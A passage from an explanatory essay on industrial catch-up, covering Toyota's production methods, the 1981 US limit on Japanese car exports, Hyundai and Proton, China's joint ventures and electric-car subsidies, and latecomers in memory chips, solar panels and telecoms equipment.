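Small batches save the cost of making and storing parts that nobody needs yet. They also limit the damage from a fault. If a die is slightly out of shape, the workers who fit the panels will notice after a few hundred bad ones instead of many thousands.

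Taiichi Ohno, the Toyota manager behind most of these changes, also reversed the way parts moved through the factory. In an American plant, each department made parts to a schedule and sent them on, even if the next department had fallen behind. From 1948 Ohno had engine workers fetch only what they needed from the previous station. He later introduced paper tags, called kanban, to signal when each station should make more. He took the idea partly from how American supermarkets restocked their shelves. Toyota extended the tags to all its own workshops in 1962 and to all outside parts deliveries in 1965.

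Toyota kept so few spare parts that one fault could halt the factory, so it had to stop faults from recurring. In 1955 it gave assembly workers buttons to stop the line when they saw a defect. Fixing a loose bracket at once takes less work than taking a finished car apart to reach it. Each stop reduced output, but it also made supervisors look for the cause. The Kaizen Institute (2016) compares Toyota's Takaoka plant with GM. Any worker at Takaoka could stop the line, but it almost never stopped. At GM, only senior managers could stop the line for anything other than safety, yet machine and delivery problems often halted it.

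Toyota tripled the number of vehicles it made per worker between 1955 and 1957, and raised it another 60% by 1964. After adjusting for working hours, spare capacity and the share of parts each company made itself, Cusumano finds that Toyota had passed GM, Ford and Chrysler in productivity by 1965. The American carmakers' productivity then stagnated until the early 1980s.

Heavier investment doesn't explain this, because Toyota and Nissan had about as much capital per worker as the American companies when they overtook them. Nissan's record suggests that Toyota's system wasn't the whole explanation either. Nissan didn't adopt kanban in this period and relied more on automation, yet its output per worker rose fivefold between 1955 and 1964. It did speed up its die changes and ask for more frequent deliveries, so those practices may have mattered more than kanban.

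Some of the savings came at workers' expense. After the war, Japanese carmakers fired large numbers of people, undercut the industrial unions and promised lifetime jobs to selected employees in return for cooperation. Toyota's and Nissan's subsidiaries, which did about half the work on each small car, paid 80% of the parent companies' wages.

### Oil shocks and export limits

Japanese factories caught up before Japanese sales did. In 1970 the industry exported only about 20% of its production. Then petrol prices jumped in 1973–74 and again in 1979, and many Americans wanted smaller cars, which Japanese companies already made well. Japanese sales in the US tripled between 1970 and 1976 to more than a million cars, or 8% of the market, according to American Compass' *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit*. By 1980 Japanese carmakers had about a fifth of the US market, and Japan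 had become the world's largest vehicle producer.

US carmakers and their main union asked for protection. On 1 May 1981 Japan agreed to a "voluntary" limit on its car exports to the US, initially set at 1.68 million a year. Feenstra (1984), in *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*, points out that the agreement limited the number of cars, not their value. A Japanese company could therefore still increase its US revenue by selling more expensive cars.

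Scarcity also made dearer models relatively more attractive to buyers. If it adds $1,100 to every car, a $5,000 model costs 22% more but a $10,000 model only 11% more. The average price of a Japanese import rose from $5,150 in 1980 to $8,050 in 1985. Macmillan's *Prices of Japanese Car Imports* divides the $2,900 increase into three parts:

- $1,650 for better cars, which were larger and more powerful
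- $1,100 in extra profit for Japanese producers because cars were scarce
- $150 that prices would have risen anyway

By 1985 the limit was 2.3 million cars, so the extra profit came to about $2.5 billion a year. *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra, 1988) estimated the welfare cost of the limit at more than $1,000 per imported car in 1983 and 1984. An earlier study by Feenstra had found little effect on American jobs. The limit gave US carmakers time to improve, but it gave their strongest competitors money and a reason to move into more profitable cars. Toyota launched its luxury brand, Lexus, in 1989.

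Cars built in the US didn't count towards the limit. Honda began making cars in Ohio in 1982, and Nissan opened a plant in Tennessee in 1983. Both had announced their plans before the agreement, so fear of restrictions and a wish to be near customers must also have played a part.

### General Motors' joint plant with Toyota

GM's most direct response was to learn from Toyota. In 1984 the two companies reopened a factory in Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years earlier, and named it NUMMI. Toyota managed it, and most of the first workers had worked there under GM and belonged to the same union. Toyota could try its methods on American workers without building a new factory.

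John Krafcik, a researcher at MIT, compared four plants in 1986 and later extended the study to 38. MacDuffie and Pil (2012) explain that he corrected for differences between the plants, since a plant that does more of the work itself will naturally need more hours. Womack, Jones and Roos (1990), in *The Machine That Changed the World*, made his results famous:

| Plant | Assembly hours per car | Defects per 100 cars | Stock of parts |
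|---|---|---|---|
| GM, Framingham | 31 | About 130 | Two weeks |
| NUMMI, Fremont | 19 | 45 | Two days |
| Toyota, Takaoka | 16 | 45 | Two hours |

Toyota's Takaoka plant needed about half as many hours as GM's Framingham plant and produced about a third as many defects. NUMMI matched Takaoka on defects and came close on hours with a largely American workforce, which is strong evidence that the methods didn't depend on Japanese workers. But Framingham was a poor plant even by GM's standards, so the table exaggerates the overall gap between the two companies.

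NUMMI also compared well with a more radical alternative, Volvo's Uddevalla plant in Sweden, where small teams assembled whole cars. *Point/Counterpoint*, a debate about the two factories, cites a comparison in which NUMMI needed 21 hours per car and Uddevalla needed 40.

GM could see all this inside its own joint venture, but changing its other factories took many years. Stop buttons help little if managers punish people for pressing them, and a plant can't run on two hours of parts if its suppliers deliver every two weeks. GM also spent tens of billions of dollars on new factories and automation in the 1980s, which did little to solve these problems. Toyota was half GM's size in 1990 and passed it in 2008.

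### Hyundai buys, copies and develops

South Korea's first attempt at a modern car industry failed despite protection. In 1962 the government banned imports of complete cars and let a company called Saenara import parts duty-free. Saenara assembled Nissan Bluebirds from kits, spent $3.2 million of the country's scarce foreign currency on parts in a year, and stopped production in July 1963. *Korea's Automotive Industry* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2014), an official Korean study, reports that the next favoured company, Shinjin, used its monopoly to import more kits and did little to develop local parts.

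Saenara did leave Korea with some trained people. It had sent technicians to Nissan, where they photographed factories and collected so many documents that Nissan's executives ordered them to stop. The 28 technicians at Nissan when Saenara collapsed finished their training and went to work for other Korean carmakers.

The government approved Hyundai's plans partly to end Shinjin's monopoly. Hyundai began assembling the Ford Cortina in November 1968. Ford sent ten engineers to help, according to The Korean Car Blog's *Hyundai Story*, and output rose from 614 cars in 1968 to 7,009 in 1973.

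By then the government wanted carmakers to develop Korean models. Hyundai lacked the technology to design one alone, so it bought what it needed from several foreign companies. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Pony Opens the 'My Car Era'* lists a 1973 contract with Italdesign for the body and another with Mitsubishi for the engine, gearbox and rear axle. In 1974 Hyundai hired George Turnbull, a former British Leyland executive. According to Hyundai Motor Group's own history, Hyundai's engineers took a sample car apart to work out how to make the suspension, steering and brakes.

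The result was the Pony, which went into production at the end of 1975. Hyundai built a factory that could make 50,000 cars a year, seven times its output in 1973. In *Crisis Construction and Organizational Learning*, the management scholar Linsu Kim argues that the company's leaders created crises to make people learn faster. He says a firm's ability to absorb technology depends on what its people already know and how hard they work to learn. Hyundai added knowledge by hiring people with foreign experience, and it made its people work harder by setting targets it didn't yet know how to meet.

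Hyundai also avoided depending on a single partner. Mitsubishi later invested in the company on condition that Hyundai's management stayed independent. Daewoo, a Korean competitor half-owned by GM, couldn't sell its cars freely in Western Europe or North America until the venture ended.

Hyundai's next big gamble was the Excel, a small car for the US. The company built a production line for 300,000 cars a year, though it had sold only 50,000 in Korea in 1981. It practised in Canada first, where the standards were easier to meet. In 1987 the Excel cost $5,195, compared with $5,849 for a Honda Civic and $6,299 for a Nissan Sentra. Hyundai sold 168,882 in 1986 and 263,610 in 1987. The limit on Japanese exports helped, because Japanese companies were moving to larger cars, which left less competition among cheap ones.

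Even then, Hyundai relied on Mitsubishi for its most important technology. Two Hyundai engineers wrote in *The Design and Development of the Hyundai Alpha Engine* (Lee and Rho, 1989) that the company had grown using bought-in technology, with little design or research of its own. In 1984 Hyundai had begun building a research centre for engines and gearboxes, and it recruited Hyun-Soon Lee, a Korean engineer who had worked at GM, to lead development of the Alpha engine. The Alpha reached production in 1991, 23 years after Hyundai's first Cortina.

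### Hyundai's quality failure and recovery

American buyers soon found that the cheap Excel was also unreliable. Hyundai's US sales fell sharply after 1988, and its cars ranked last in quality surveys for more than five years. In 1998 owners reported almost 270 problems per 100 new Hyundais in a survey by J.D. Power, a market research company. According to *Unpacking the ‘black box’ of a Korean big fast follower*, Womack and colleagues doubted Korean carmakers' prospects because of Hyundai's failure in the US.

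Hyundai began its main quality programme in 1999 and later put the department responsible under the chairman's direct control. A new model had to meet the quality target for each stage of development before moving to the next. Hyundai graded its suppliers from one to five stars and dropped those with the lowest grades. It also offered American buyers a ten-year, 100,000-mile warranty. This gave sceptical buyers a reason to trust its promises, because the warranty would have been ruinously expensive if the cars had kept breaking down.

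By 2004 Hyundai was down to 102 problems per 100 cars, one more than Toyota. *Unpacking the 'black box'* attributes Hyundai's success since 2000 largely to the skills of its production engineers. Hyundai did not rely on cooperative assembly workers as Toyota did, because its relations with its workers remained hostile.

Parity came at different times for different parts of the business, so the table names the measure in each case:

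| | Toyota | Hyundai |
|---|---|---|
| First vehicle | 1935 | 1968, a Ford built from a kit |
| Technical parity | 1965, in factory productivity (30 years) | 2004, in new-car faults (36 years) |
| Leading market position | 2008, largest carmaker (73 years) | 2022, third-largest group (54 years) |
| What was scarce | Home customers and capital | Designs, engines, engineers and home customers |
| How the company obtained it or managed without | Import limits, adaptable machines, small batches and later exports | Licences, foreign experts, its own research centre and exports |

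The 2022 ranking in *Hyundai Motor Group* (Rhee, Kim and Barnett, 2022) includes Kia, which Hyundai took over in 1999 after Kia went bankrupt in 1997. GM bought Daewoo's car business, and Renault bought Samsung's. Hyundai was the only large Korean carmaker to come through the Asian financial crisis under Korean control, so its success is weak evidence of a typical protected company's chances.

### Protected but left behind

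Malaysia tried a similar policy with worse results. In 1983 its government founded Proton with Mitsubishi as a minority partner. Proton's first car, the 1985 Saga, was a modified Mitsubishi. High duties on imported cars made it much cheaper than its competitors, and by the early 1990s Proton was selling well over half the cars in Malaysia.

Proton did learn to make its own technology. It bought Lotus, the British sports-car maker, in 1996 and launched an engine developed with Lotus's help in 2004, 19 years after the Saga. Hyundai had needed 23 years to reach that point. So lacking its own engine doesn't explain why Proton fell behind.

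The bigger difference was in sales abroad. Proton exported some cars to Britain and elsewhere, but most of its buyers were Malaysians with few affordable alternatives. At its peak it sold roughly 200,000 cars a year, while Hyundai made more than a million in 1994, so Proton had to spread the cost of each new model and engine over far fewer cars. It also faced less pressure to fix its faults than Hyundai did in America, where disappointed customers could buy a Toyota. Government policy favoured parts suppliers owned by ethnic Malays, which made it harder for Proton to drop weak ones.

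The protection also didn't shield Proton from local competition. Perodua, a second Malaysian carmaker that relied on Japan's Daihatsu for its technology, overtook Proton in 2006 with small, cheap cars. By 2016 Proton had only about an eighth of the market and needed a government loan of 1.5 billion ringgit, then nearly $400 million. The following year the Chinese carmaker Geely bought 49.9% of the company and took over its management, and Proton's next new model was a Geely design.

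## Why did China fall short in petrol cars and lead in electric ones?

China made foreign carmakers share ownership of their Chinese factories for almost 40 years, but its own companies never made petrol cars as good as the best foreign ones. They took the lead only after the industry began moving to electric cars, which take different skills to make. Government support greatly sped up the change. That support also came at a lucky time, when batteries were improving quickly and most established carmakers were paying little attention to electric cars.

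### Market access in return for technology

China built only 2,600 passenger cars in 1978. That year a delegation from GM introduced Chinese officials to the idea of a joint venture, in which the foreign company would supply designs and know-how and the Chinese partner would supply the factory and workers. American Motors set up the first one in Beijing in 1983, and Volkswagen followed in Shanghai in 1984. The arrangement became known as "technology for market", and The Monkey Cage's *U.S. trade negotiators want to end China's forced tech transfers* (2019) traces it to the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping.

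The early joint ventures taught their Chinese partners little. China charged a tariff of about 250% on finished cars, and foreign companies avoided it by shipping kits of parts for Chinese workers to assemble, much as Saenara had done in Korea. In 1994 the government banned the kits, required joint ventures to set up research centres and use local parts, and capped foreign ownership at 50%, a limit it kept until 2022.

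The Chinese partners were all state-owned companies, and for years most of them only built their foreign partners' cars. SAIC, Volkswagen's partner in Shanghai, didn't launch its Roewe brand until 2006, 22 years after their joint venture began. It based the first Roewe on a British Rover design it had bought, not on a Volkswagen.

### What the Chinese partners learned

Joint ventures may have given the state companies less reason to improve their own cars. *Joint ventures and technology adoption* (Howell, 2018) examines how Chinese carmakers responded to new fuel-economy standards. Companies could meet the standards by improving their technology or by reducing quality, for example by selling less powerful cars. Howell found that companies with joint ventures cut quality and price relative to companies without them. She concluded that the policy had backfired.

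Her explanation is that a state company's better cars would take sales from its own joint venture. Suppose the company earns 12,000 yuan on each car of its own brand and 10,000 yuan, its half of the profit, on each joint-venture car. If 60% of the people who buy its new model would otherwise have bought the joint-venture car, the company gains only:

12,000 − 0.6 × 10,000 = 6,000 yuan per car

A company with no foreign partner would gain the full 12,000, so it has twice as much reason to develop the model.

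Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2024), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, found a more positive effect. They used J.D. Power surveys of Chinese car owners, which show how quickly faults declined:

| Maker | Faults per 100 cars, 2001–03 | Faults per 100 cars, 2014 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 | 66% |
| Their Chinese partners, under their own brands | 485 | 123 | 75% |
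| Chinese companies without foreign partners | 348 | 133 | 62% |

The Chinese partners improved most, but they started with the worst cars, so their faults may have been easier to fix. Bai and colleagues therefore looked at what each car did well. BMW's joint venture with Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, while Toyota's with FAW makes cars with better interiors. If Brilliance's own cars also have relatively good engines and FAW's have relatively good interiors, the Chinese companies have probably learned from their foreign partners.

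The researchers found this pattern, but it was weak. When a joint venture's car scored one standard deviation higher on some feature, its Chinese partner's own cars scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on that feature than other Chinese companies' cars. The pattern held for ventures from the 1980s and 1990s, when the Chinese partners knew too little about cars for anyone to have matched them to foreign companies by their strengths. Workers who changed jobs and suppliers that served both companies seem to have spread much of the knowledge.

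In total, Bai and colleagues attribute 8.3% of the partners' improvement from 2001 to 2014 to shared ownership. This doesn't include what every Chinese carmaker could learn from having foreign factories and suppliers nearby. According to Stanford SCCEI's *How Much Do China’s Joint Venture Requirements Promote Knowledge Transfers*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, a company learned only 4% to 20% more from its own joint venture than from the presence of foreign carmakers.

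The two studies are compatible, because a state company could learn skills from its partner and still have little reason to use them in a car that would compete with its partner's. China probably gained more from having foreign carmakers in the country than from owning half of their factories.

### Why engines were hard to master

In a four-cylinder engine running at 3,000 revolutions a minute, fuel burns in 100 bursts every second. Engineers have to make the engine powerful, quiet, clean and durable, and improving one often makes another worse. An automatic gearbox adds precisely cut gears, hydraulics and software that controls when to change gear. The final drawings give the dimensions of every part, but they don't show the failed versions the designers learned from when choosing those dimensions.

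A joint venture could build a Volkswagen engine well from Volkswagen's drawings, but most of the design work stayed in Germany. Many Chinese companies without a foreign partner bought Mitsubishi engines made in Shenyang and Harbin. Even Hyundai took 23 years to put its own engine into production, and China's state carmakers could earn good money from their partners' cars without trying to develop their own engines.

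The leading carmakers also kept improving their engines, and they could spread the cost over millions of cars a year. Chinese petrol cars became much more reliable, but a company whose cars are slightly worse than Toyota's has to sell them for less, which leaves less money to develop the next engine.

### Motors and phone batteries

An electric motor has few moving parts and usually needs only one gear. *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this lowered the technical barrier enough for companies from outside the industry to enter. Decades of engine research gave established carmakers little protection against these new competitors. The phone maker Xiaomi began selling its first electric car in March 2024, soon after reports that Apple had dropped a similar project.

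The battery is the most expensive part of an electric car and one of the hardest to make. A factory coats thin metal foils with chemicals, then stacks or rolls them into cells, and a tiny impurity can start a fire. Chinese companies already made cells like these for phones and laptops. BYD, which Wang Chuanfu founded in 1995 to make rechargeable batteries, supplied Motorola and Nokia and bought a small carmaker in 2003. CATL began in 2011 as an offshoot of a company that made batteries for consumer electronics, and BMW's joint venture became an important early customer.

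By 2023 CATL had 43.1% of the Chinese market for electric-car batteries and 36.8% of the world market. BYD makes both cars and batteries, so it could keep the savings from cheaper cells or pass them on to customers. Both companies had started out knowing how to make batteries, a skill that petrol carmakers had never needed.

### Creating demand at home

Early electric cars were expensive and couldn't go far. China began subsidising them in 2009, but in 2011 only about 8,000 were sold. The government kept supporting them with rebates for buyers and an exemption from the 10% sales tax.

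Some large cities also limit how many new cars people can register, and give out number plates by lottery or auction. *The Effect of Vehicle Ownership Restrictions on China's Car Sales* estimates that these limits cut national sales of new cars by 9.2% in 2015, or 1.86 million cars. Buyers of electric cars were exempt or could get plates much more easily, so an electric car could be the only new car available to someone in Beijing who kept losing the lottery.

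Later rules put pressure on manufacturers too. Under the dual-credit system, carmakers earn credits for electric cars and need credits if their petrol cars use too much fuel. Dustmann and Zhang (2025) found that the system made electric cars cheaper relative to petrol ones. They also found that established carmakers held back from making high-quality electric cars because these would take sales from their existing models, while newcomers made better ones. Howell found the same conflict of interest among companies with joint ventures.

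### How much did the support cost?

CSIS estimates that the Chinese government spent $230.9 billion supporting electric vehicles from 2009 to 2023. The total covers rebates for buyers, the sales-tax exemption, charging points, research and government purchases. Rebates and the tax exemption make up most of it, so much of the money reached carmakers only through their customers. Foreign companies also benefited from some of this support.

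The figure for the tax exemption could be far too high. CSIS estimated it at $69.9 billion for 2022 and 2023 by assuming an average price for electric cars and calculating the tax buyers would otherwise have paid. China's tax authority reported only $30.2 billion for those two years. Using the official figures would reduce the 15-year total to about $191 billion.

But the estimate also leaves out several kinds of support:

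- small local rebates
- cheap land, electricity and loans
- local governments' investments, such as the 5 billion yuan that the city of Hefei put into the carmaker NIO in 2020
- subsidies to mining, chemical and battery companies, including $809 million for CATL in 2023 alone

CSIS thinks the support it did not count could be about as large as the amount it counted, so the true total might be much higher. Support per vehicle fell from $13,860 in 2018 to just under $4,800 in 2023, when support still equaled 11.4% of the value of sales.

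### How Chinese batteries became cheaper

In 2016 the government restricted its subsidies to cars with batteries from approved Chinese suppliers, including BYD and CATL. Korean and Japanese companies made better or cheaper batteries at the time, so Chinese buyers paid more. The rule gave BYD and CATL the orders they needed to gain experience.

Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, estimated the value of that experience. They used data on electric cars in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, worked back from car prices to the cost of each battery, and compared suppliers that suddenly gained orders with those that didn't. Each time a supplier doubled the total number of batteries it had ever made, its costs fell by 9.2%:

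cost = starting cost × 0.908^(number of doublings)

Suppose two companies have each made one gigawatt-hour of batteries at the same cost. One goes on to reach a total of 64 gigawatt-hours, doubling its total output six times, and its costs fall by 44%. The other reaches a total of four, doubling twice, and its costs fall by 18%. The larger company can then make a battery for about a third less than its rival.

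Stanford SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies* attributes 42% of the fall in battery costs over the period to experience and another 34% to improvements shared by the whole industry. Subsidies and experience also reinforced each other. Buyers' subsidies alone would have raised electric-car sales by 28%, and experience alone would have raised them by 95%, but together they raised sales by 204%. These are model estimates, because the researchers couldn't see the companies' actual costs. They fit with what happened abroad, where the share of electric models using Chinese batteries rose from almost none in 2016 to 11% in 2020.

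The rule worked partly because of its timing. A few large orders can double a new supplier's total output, which may take an established supplier years. Barwick and colleagues calculate that if China had introduced the rule five years later, it would have been worse off than without it.

### Tesla in Shanghai

China let Tesla build a factory in Shanghai without a Chinese partner, and the city gave it a low tax rate. The factory produced its first cars at the end of 2019. Within a few years, Tesla raised the share of parts made in China from about 30% to more than 95%. Local suppliers had to meet its standards for quality, price and volume, and they could then sell similar parts to Chinese carmakers. This probably helped BYD, NIO and others, though it's hard to say how much, because suppliers were also learning as their Chinese customers grew.

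Tesla also made China look like a successful car exporter before most Chinese brands were. *China's Electric Vehicle Industry's Internationalization* (Mazzocco, 2023) reports that Tesla accounted for 40% of China's electric-car exports in early 2023. By October 2026 its share had fallen to about a tenth, based on figures in Yicai Global's *China's Car Sales Fall for 13th Straight Month in October* (2026). The later total includes plug-in hybrids, which Tesla doesn't make, but BYD alone exported almost three times as many cars from China as Tesla did that month.

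### Record exports and weak profits in 2026

Battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids made up a record 67.5% of China's retail car sales in October 2026. Xinhua's *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market* (2026) gives a lower share, 64.3%, because its figure includes exports, lorries and buses. The record partly reflects a weak market. Retail sales of electric cars and plug-in hybrids fell by 14% from a year earlier, but sales of petrol cars fell by 45%.

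Exports made up for much of this. China exported 9.27 million vehicles in the first ten months of 2026, of which 4.61 million were electric or plug-in hybrid, according to Global Times' *China's NEV exports hit 606,000 units in October, up 140% year-on-year* (2026). The other half or so ran mainly on petrol or diesel. City News Service's *China Auto Exports Hit 9.74 Million in Jan-Oct* (2026) lists Russia as the largest buyer, and most Western and Japanese carmakers left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Chinese companies can therefore sell many petrol cars without being the best at making them, especially in markets that the leading carmakers have left.

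BYD shows both the strength of the industry and its problems. It ranked fourth among the world's carmakers in the third quarter, according to ChinaTechNews' *BYD November Sales Top 500,000 Vehicles to Hit Yearly High* (2026), and its overseas sales rose 83% in the first eleven months to 1.68 million. But total sales fell 1.4% to 4.12 million, so sales in China must have fallen about a quarter. BYD had been aiming to sell at least 5 million vehicles in the full year. The stock-market article *BYD Aktie* (2026) reports that BYD's net profit fell more than 55% in the first quarter, to 4.1 billion yuan (about $610 million).

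A long price war is one reason for the weak profits. China had about 200 electric-vehicle makers in 2024, few of them profitable, and local governments often keep struggling companies alive. Kynge (2025), in *Can the West recover from China’s hi-tech knockout blow?*, calls this "involution", competition so intense that profit margins almost disappear. President Xi Jinping complained about destructive discounting in July 2025. The discounts have since spread abroad, and BYD offered almost 40% off some models in Germany in November 2026.

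Foreign governments are also limiting sales. The US imposed a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024, and lawmakers were close to agreeing on a complete ban by December 2026. The EU added tariffs on Chinese electric cars and then, from 1 December 2026, a quota of about 192,000 hybrids over 200 days. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *BYD* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the quota could cut China's hybrid exports to the EU by 50% to 60%. The quota gives exporters a reason to sell more expensive models, as the American limit on Japanese cars did in 1981. BYD is also setting up production inside the restricted market, as Honda and Nissan did. Its factory in Hungary is nearly ready, and it is negotiating to buy another in France.

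Despite the poor profits, foreign carmakers now want Chinese technology. Ford arranged to use CATL's battery technology at a factory in Michigan. Volkswagen, which brought its designs to Shanghai in 1984, agreed in 2023 to invest about $700 million in the Chinese start-up XPeng and to develop electric cars with it for the Chinese market. After a visit to China in 2025, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, called the cost and quality of Chinese cars "far superior" to what he saw in the West.

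### How much was policy and how much was luck?

Policy, earlier history and good timing each supplied part of what Chinese carmakers needed:

| What helped | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Buyers for early electric cars | Policy, through rebates, tax exemptions and number-plate rules |
| Orders for Chinese batteries | Policy, through the 2016 subsidy rule |
| Companies that could make cells | Mostly the earlier growth of China's electronics industry |
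| Better and cheaper batteries | Partly Chinese experience, partly research and production around the world |
| Slow competitors | Mostly luck, because many foreign carmakers dismissed electric cars |
| Tesla's factory | Both, because China changed its ownership rules and Tesla wanted to expand |
| High demand abroad in 2026 | Partly luck, because the war in Iran raised petrol prices |

Officials deserve some credit for the timing. They had supported electric vehicles for years before the cars sold well, partly because they doubted that China could catch up in petrol engines. But subsidies could only help a promising technology grow faster. Officials also supported cars powered by hydrogen fuel cells, and Mazzocco points out that these received similar incentives for as long as electric ones without comparable commercial success.

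The support was also wasteful. It kept many weak companies in business and encouraged them to build far more factories than the market needed. China might have reached the same position for less money, though it's hard to know which companies the government could safely have let fail in 2015.

China's success in cars therefore shows only that its companies could take the lead after the technology changed, in a field where they could buy or make every essential input. They made their own batteries and motors, bought lithium mines abroad, and acquired brands such as Volvo and MG when they needed a reputation in Europe. Foreign tariffs and quotas limit where Chinese companies can sell their cars, but came too late to stop the companies from learning to build them.

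## Where else have latecomers caught up, and where have they failed?

Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips in about a decade, and Samsung then overtook the Japanese. Chinese companies now lead in solar panels and telecoms equipment. But Soviet computer makers were further behind in 1979 than in 1951, despite copying IBM's best-selling machines, and China's C919 airliner still flies on Western engines. Some of the latecomers that failed did the same things as those that succeeded, so the failures are worth studying as closely as the successes.

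### How Japan overtook the US in memory chips

A computer's main memory is made of DRAM chips, which store data in a huge grid of identical cells. In the 1970s a new generation with four times the capacity appeared every three or four years, from the 1K chip (about 1,000 bits) to the 4K, 16K and 64K. This grid is easier to design than a processor, so memory companies compete mainly on how cheaply and reliably they can make the chips.

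Japanese memory chip makers were at first a generation behind the Americans. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, describes how American companies released the 4K chip just as the Japanese were closing in on the 1K, then the 16K as they were closing in on the 4K. In the late 1970s the Japanese developed the 16K and 64K chips together, and they had a 64K chip in 1979, at nearly the same time as the Americans.

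They also put more of their research into manufacturing than into new designs. In 1980 the American computer maker Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers. Chips from the best American supplier had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one, and the Japanese chips cost less. Japan's share of the DRAM market reached 80% in 1987, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Most American producers, including Intel, gave up making DRAM.

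From 1973 to 1978, Japanese chipmakers spent 17.8% of their sales on factories and equipment, compared with 12% for American ones. The Japanese chipmakers were divisions of large electronics companies such as NEC and Hitachi, which could use profits from other products to build new factories when chip sales fell. Most of their American competitors sold only chips and tended to cut investment in a downturn. IBM and AT&T could have afforded to keep investing, but US antitrust rules stopped them from selling chips on the open market.

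Japan's government helped with tariffs, easy credit and a research programme that ran from 1976 to 1980. Historians disagree about how much the programme achieved, since only 15% to 20% of its budget went to joint laboratories.

Japan's lead in memory chips didn't spread to the rest of the chip industry. Intel kept its lead in microprocessors, which run a computer's programs and are much harder to design than memory chips. Shin found no change of leader in that market between 1971 and 2015. Yet when American chipmakers lost market share in the mid-1980s, many people thought US dominance of science-based industries might be ending (Langlois and Steinmueller 1999).

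### How Samsung overtook Japan

Samsung produced its first 64K chip in 1984, five years after the Japanese had developed theirs. A Korean government research institute had advised against trying because it thought a country needed more than 100 million people, an income of more than $10,000 a head and enough domestic demand to absorb half its chips. In East Asia, only Japan met those conditions. Samsung went ahead anyway and lost money on memory chips for seven years in a row, and its other businesses had to cover the losses.

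Japanese companies allegedly cut prices to drive the newcomers out. Then, in 1986, the US and Japan effectively set a minimum price for DRAM. The agreement was meant to help American chipmakers, but it also gave Samsung and other Korean companies time to earn back some of what they had spent. Like the earlier limit on car exports, it raised Japanese profits, in this case by an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion.

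Samsung made two risky technical choices. The first was to make chips on 8-inch wafers when almost everyone else used 6-inch ones. The new equipment normally cost 1.4 times as much and made each wafer 1.8 times as productive. Samsung ordered it during a recession, when suppliers were offering discounts, and paid only 1.2 times as much. Its equipment cost for each chip, compared with a 6-inch factory, was therefore:

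1.2 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.67

The second choice was whether to fit more cells on a chip by digging them into the silicon or by stacking them on top of it. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest producers, chose to dig, but had to switch to stacking when too many chips came out faulty. Samsung had chosen stacking from the start. It became the largest DRAM maker in 1992, and Korea passed Japan in DRAM in 1998, according to the museum's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*.

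Samsung succeeded partly through luck, because the leading manufacturers had split evenly over stacking and digging. It was also free to buy machines abroad, as Chinese chipmakers today are not. In 1989 Korea imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment.

No later entrant overtook Samsung in DRAM as Samsung had overtaken the Japanese companies. Samsung kept investing when others cut back, and its spending peaked in 2003, when the rest of the industry's reached a low. DRAM also became harder to copy. In the early 1990s a chip had to meet about ten technical standards, but by the end of the decade a new type had to meet about 330, and the leading company had the most influence over those standards.

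### Solar panels

China entered the solar industry after other countries had paid for much of the early work. Gregory Nemet's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, a summary on Econbrowser of his history of the technology, starts with basic science and American research in the 1970s. In the 1980s, Japanese electronics companies sold solar cells for small products, and in 1994 Japan launched the first big programme of rooftop subsidies.

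Germany created the market that Chinese solar companies needed. Its feed-in tariff let people with solar panels sell their electricity under long-term contracts at more than the retail price. MacroPolo (2021) reports that Germany raised the tariff substantially in 2000 and 2004, and that its renewables market soon quadrupled. German companies also developed, and were willing to sell, machines that automated much of panel production.

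Almost all the founders of China's solar companies had trained in Australia, where a university group in Sydney held several records for solar cell efficiency. One of them started Suntech in 2001. Its panels passed the tests that cautious German buyers required, and it raised money on the New York Stock Exchange. Chinese companies eventually bought about $30 billion of manufacturing equipment from Europe, the US and Japan, much of it with Western investors' money. By 2008 China was the world's largest producer of solar cells.

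Cheap labour helped in those early years but mattered less as factories automated. The Chinese state became important after 2009, when it arranged credit lines worth billions of dollars. It introduced a feed-in tariff in 2011, just as European demand was weakening, and from 2013 China was also the largest market.

The US imposed tariffs on Chinese solar panels in 2012, and the EU agreed a minimum price with Chinese exporters in 2013. By then Chinese companies were already much larger than their competitors. Suntech's main Chinese subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013, but Chinese companies now have more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of production.

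ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) criticizes the surge's effect on solar technology. It recommends that governments pay more for alternatives to crystalline silicon, the design used in almost all panels, and enforce trade law more strictly. If cheap Chinese panels did crowd out a better design, China's lead came with some loss of future progress. Either way, Chinese companies won by making an established design very cheaply.

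### Huawei and telephone networks

Huawei began in 1987 by reselling telephone exchanges from Hong Kong, when foreign companies supplied most of the equipment in China's networks. By 1994 it was selling a large digital exchange of its own, mainly in small towns and rural areas that foreign suppliers such as Ericsson and Alcatel had neglected. In the late 1990s it hired IBM to reorganise how it developed products. Its low costs and large engineering staff helped it win customers in developing countries and later in Europe.

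Huawei passed Ericsson in 2012 to become the largest maker of telecoms equipment, 25 years after Huawei was founded. Chinese state banks had lent money to Huawei's foreign customers, and the collapse of the internet boom in 2000 had hurt all its established competitors. Lucent merged with Alcatel in 2006, and Canada's Nortel went bankrupt in 2009.

Cisco, the leading American maker of internet routers, sued Huawei in 2003, alleging that it had copied Cisco's software, and Huawei agreed to change some products. But copying Cisco's routers wouldn't explain Huawei's success in mobile networks, where Ericsson and Nokia were the leaders. Huawei could also buy the best chips on the open market until 2019, so it didn't have to make every part of a network at once.

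### Why copying IBM didn't save Soviet computing

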